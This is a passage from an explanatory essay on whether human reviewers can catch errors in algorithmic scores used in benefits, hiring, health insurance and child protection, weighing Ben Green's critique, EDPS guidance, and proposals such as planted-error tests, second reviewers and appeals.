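Such a manager can discover at interview that a green applicant is unsuitable, but nobody learns that a red applicant would have been excellent, so the employer's own results will make the score look better than it is. The ICO examined how managers worked but did not measure how many rejected applicants were qualified. It now expects employers either to review every applicant properly or to treat the decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards.

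In health insurance, most claims about poor review are still allegations. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. The software compared diagnoses with a list of accepted procedures, so it was a matching rule, like MiDAS.

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth allege that the company cut off payment for care too early using nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. They say that more than 90 percent of the denials patients appeal are overturned. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the contract claims go ahead without ruling on whether they were true. Even if the 90 percent figure is accurate, it covers only appealed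 denials, which were probably the least justified.

In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee found from company records that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. These figures don't show whether an algorithm caused the increase or how many of the denials were wrong.

The hospital sepsis warning system that missed two-thirds of cases is a clearer example of a weak score. It was made by Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 at their hospital. They also checked how much the alerts added to what doctors already knew. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the system flagged only 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

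Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it, so a hospital can't rely on the Michigan result to judge how well its current version works. Locally trained versions will also differ from one another, so each hospital has to test its own.

### Sorting the failures

Most of these systems failed in more than one way. The table groups the failures by cause and gives a check that could have revealed each one.

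| Cause | Where it appeared | A check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or weak score or rule | MiDAS's averaged wages; OxRec's swapped formulas; Epic's first sepsis model | Recalculate a sample by hand; test on local cases |
| Uninformed reviewer | Illinois's "probabilities"; Dutch childcare staff who saw no reasons; OxRec's training | Ask staff what a score means and what could have raised it |
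| Too little time or authority | Hiring managers with too many applications; the Los Angeles memo on unsubstantiated allegations | Compare the workload with the time needed; read the rules staff must follow |
| No monitoring | OxRec for seven years; MiDAS for almost two | Repeat the first two checks on a schedule |

AURA doesn't fit any of these groups, because the county rejected it before reviewers could make errors with it. It is the only case here in which an agency saw the rate of false flags early enough to decide whether it could handle them.

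The evidence is much stronger for the first cause than for the second and third. Inspectors can read program code and auditors can reverse a finding, but none of these investigations tested reviewers on cases with known errors.

Fixing one cause of failure can also leave another in place. When the Dutch probation service corrects OxRec's formulas, officers will see better scores, but they will be no better at recognizing a wrong score unless the service also changes their training and shows them which answers raised the score.

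## Should an individual reviewer be the main safeguard?

Once the Dutch probation service has corrected OxRec's formulas, its officers will again decide case by case whether to follow the score. Green thinks governments should stop relying on this kind of check. His argument has four steps:

1. A rule that requires a reviewer protects people only if reviewers can tell when a score is wrong.
2. Most studies suggest that they can't.
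3. The promise of review still reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt scores they should have fixed or rejected, and front-line staff take the blame when something goes wrong.
4. Lawmakers should therefore make agencies justify both the score and the review before using either.

### Are reviewers able to do it?

Besides laboratory experiments, Green cites police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. He borrows an explanation from Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial automation in 1983. Organizations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check the machine. If a model predicts rearrest better than probation officers do, an officer will struggle to tell which of its predictions are wrong.

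This explanation works better for wrong predictions than for missing facts. Allegheny County's screeners often made good decisions even when scores had been wrongly lowered, as Green briefly acknowledges. Later results from bail courts are mixed even on predictions, so an agency can't use Green's second step to tell how its own staff would perform.

### False assurance and blame

The third step is about how the promise of review affects other people's decisions. Green considers two reasons an agency might want staff to override a score often. If the agency doesn't trust the score's accuracy, he says, it should improve the score or stop using it. If the score leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the score.

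His second answer is too strict. An incomplete score, such as Allegheny County's, can help if reviewers supply the missing facts, and an agency can test whether they do.

Green makes a better case with Wisconsin's *Loomis* decision on the COMPAS risk score. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it raises all the concerns the court hoped judicial discretion would settle.

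Green's main example of blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although Green reports that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green would not excuse staff entirely, but he would hold them less responsible when nobody could reasonably have expected them to catch the error.

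The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, shares this concern. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such workers "moral crumple zones". They take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The EDPS wants investigators to look for the causes of a missed warning, such as an unmanageable number of alerts, before they blame the person who missed it.

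These cases show that leaders and vendors sometimes shift blame, but not how often. They also do not show that officials would have rejected a system if they could not have promised human review.

### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes that agencies first write a report justifying the system. He would rule out some uses from the start, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, he considers how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the score is. A trustworthy score has passed tests of accuracy and fairness for the task, and its code, training data and development are open to scrutiny. The standard is higher when a mistake could do more harm.

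| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Score is not trustworthy | People decide; the score plays a part only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Score is trustworthy | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; the score plays a part only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people are to make decisions using the score, the agency must also show that reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests testing members of the public in a laboratory first, because this is quick and harms nobody, and then testing practitioners. The agency would have to assume that review doesn't work until evidence showed otherwise, and plan how to monitor reviewers after launch.

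Planting errors among the files that the agency's own staff review would be a more realistic test than a laboratory study, where participants lack the records and pressures of the real job.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on the uses, effects and governance of a surveillance technology. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting before it votes. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they do for new regulations.

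Public approval can become a formality, just as a reviewer's signature can. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual demanded nondisclosure agreements.

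Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, describe a similar weakness in US benefit programs. When an agency does ask for public comment on a new rule, it has usually finished its plans and is unlikely to change them much. Thirty days may also be too short for the public to understand a system that took years to build. Green himself calls public participation an open challenge. A council could at least refuse to vote until the agency's report includes the share of planted errors its reviewers caught.

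### Dignity, explanation and appeal

Supporters of human review can also reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official to explain the decision and listen to their response, even if the result stays the same. Green accepts part of this. He cites research in which people felt dehumanized by algorithmic decisions and found them less fair than human ones, and he agrees that decisions involving ethics and context require human judgment.

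These purposes give an agency a reason to involve a person, but not to claim that the person will catch errors. They also need their own tests, such as whether staff explain scores correctly and whether a claimant's answer ever changes the result. The Dutch childcare staff would have failed the first test, because nobody told them why the model had selected a family. Spending only a second or two on each case does little for either dignity or accuracy.

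### Changing the job around the reviewer

Several recent proposals keep the reviewer but make other people responsible too. The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions that it considers flawed, including that reviewers have real authority, that explanations help them, that people and machines do better together, and that a person can make up for a defective system. In one of its examples, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described to them. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

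Some of its other cases show that competence isn't enough. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), the welfare agency set targets for the number of debt notices, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them. Staff in either country might have passed a test with planted errors and still let wrong results through at work.

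The EDPS therefore asks organizations to give reviewers enough time, train them on real failures, and protect them from punishment for overriding the system. It also wants outside auditors to check how much reviewers rely on the score. For critical decisions, it suggests a second reviewer, who may work without knowing what the first decided.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 40 percent of wrong scores and object to 10 percent of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent and an objection from either is enough to flag a score, together they will catch 64 percent of wrong scores and object to 19 percent of correct ones. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two people looking at the same incomplete information will miss many of the same errors.

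A second reviewer still sees one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues propose a framework that includes a compliance layer as well as people who check single cases and monitor many. In a hospital, for example, a compliance officer could order the developer to retrain the model. The framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a stricter standard than having the right people in place.

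They also offer a template for recording each person's task, authority and grounds for intervening. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. They tried the template in four fields and concluded that it was practical, but they didn't measure whether it reduced harm.

*Rethinking the Loop*, which the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology published with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, gives the example of a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. In the paper, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that senior staff should correct the system rather than expect caseworkers to raise the hours for one person after another. They also want senior staff to investigate if overrides suddenly drop.

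Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would involve benefit recipients from the moment an agency first considers a system. Recipients can spot some errors better than staff can, for example when the software has attached someone else's record to their file. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that if a recipients' panel can't veto a system, it should at least have the power to demand information from the agency and its contractors. They would pay panel members without counting the money against their benefits. But they admit it is "not currently clear" what training and skills the staff who review decisions need.

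### Automating, with a strong right of appeal

If reviewers make decisions worse, an agency could remove them and spend the money on appeals. In a table, Green supports automation when the score is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement in those cases could make decisions worse. Appeals also bring in new facts. In Michigan's unemployment cases, fraud findings held up more often when staff had been in contact with the claimant.

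The main weakness of appeals is that many people never file one. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 claims. If 15 percent of those people appeal and 80 percent of them win, appeals correct 120 mistakes. A reviewer who caught 40 percent of the wrong refusals beforehand would correct 400. Half of the people wrongly refused would have to appeal for appeals to correct as many. However, the reviewer would also have to read the correct refusals and might wrongly reverse some of them.

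Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban explain that so few people might succeed on appeal because refusal letters are often vague, claimants seldom have lawyers, and hearing officers often defer to the algorithm. A strong right of appeal would therefore need a plain statement of the facts behind the decision and a hearing officer who first judges the case without seeing the score. The agency should also keep paying benefits until the appeal ends. Even then, it would have to audit a sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

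Appeals suit benefits and fines better than child protection. A claimant knows that the office has stopped a payment, and the office can make the payment later. If software wrongly screens out a hotline call about a young child, the child can't appeal, and any harm may be permanent.

### Deciding without a score

Some critics would object to a score even if it were accurate. Green notes that 62 civil society organizations asked the European Commission in 2021 to set firm limits on uses of AI including predictive policing and criminal-justice risk scores. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act banned a few uses but classed most of those on the organizations' list as "high-risk" and allowed them. The EDPS thinks employers should reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. Better reviewers won't make an inherently unjust use acceptable, and Green adds that they could make it harder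 to abolish.

An agency may also have a practical reason not to score people, because a reviewer can't correct a bad choice of which outcome the score was built to predict by reading one file carefully.

But even without a score, a bail judge has to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court. So removing the score would not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to jail people for what they might do, who would need the law on detention to change. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't commit a government to the status quo, and that other rules can limit officials' discretion.

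### If reviewers fail the test

Suppose a benefit office expects its reviewers to catch 80 of 100 planted errors, and they catch 30. The table shows who would have to respond under each proposal.

| Position | Who would have to act | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Agency leaders, and the public body that approves the system | Experiments before launch; monitoring of staff decisions afterward |
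| EDPS | The organization using the system, with outside auditors checking it | Audits, and standard measures of oversight that regulators have yet to develop |
| Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban | Senior agency staff | Override patterns, error reports, appeals and results for different groups |
| Gaube and colleagues | Whoever the agency has named at the system or compliance level | Signals and limits that the agency has written down, judged by their effect on harm |
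| Automation with appeals | Whoever runs the appeals, if hearing officers fail a similar test | Reversal rates and an audit of decisions nobody appealed |
| No score | Managers, who still answer for unaided decisions | Outcomes, and tests using files without scores |

None of these proposals sets a pass mark. Green's is the strictest before launch, because an agency whose reviewers failed couldn't start using the score with them as its safeguard. After launch, he asks for monitoring but doesn't say what result would end the approval. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen if meaningful oversight proves impossible. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the most practical instruction, to keep a human-only process ready in case the system malfunctions or causes unforeseen harm.

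A council could combine the strict approval with the fallback. It might approve the benefit office's score on condition that reviewers catch at least 60 of 100 planted errors each year, and name the director who must switch the score off if they don't. The office should also test the same staff on files without a score, because switching the score off helps only if they decide better without it. If they decide worse, the director would have to either fix whatever let the errors through, such as missing records or an impossible caseload, or ask the council to approve automatic decisions with a strong right of appeal.
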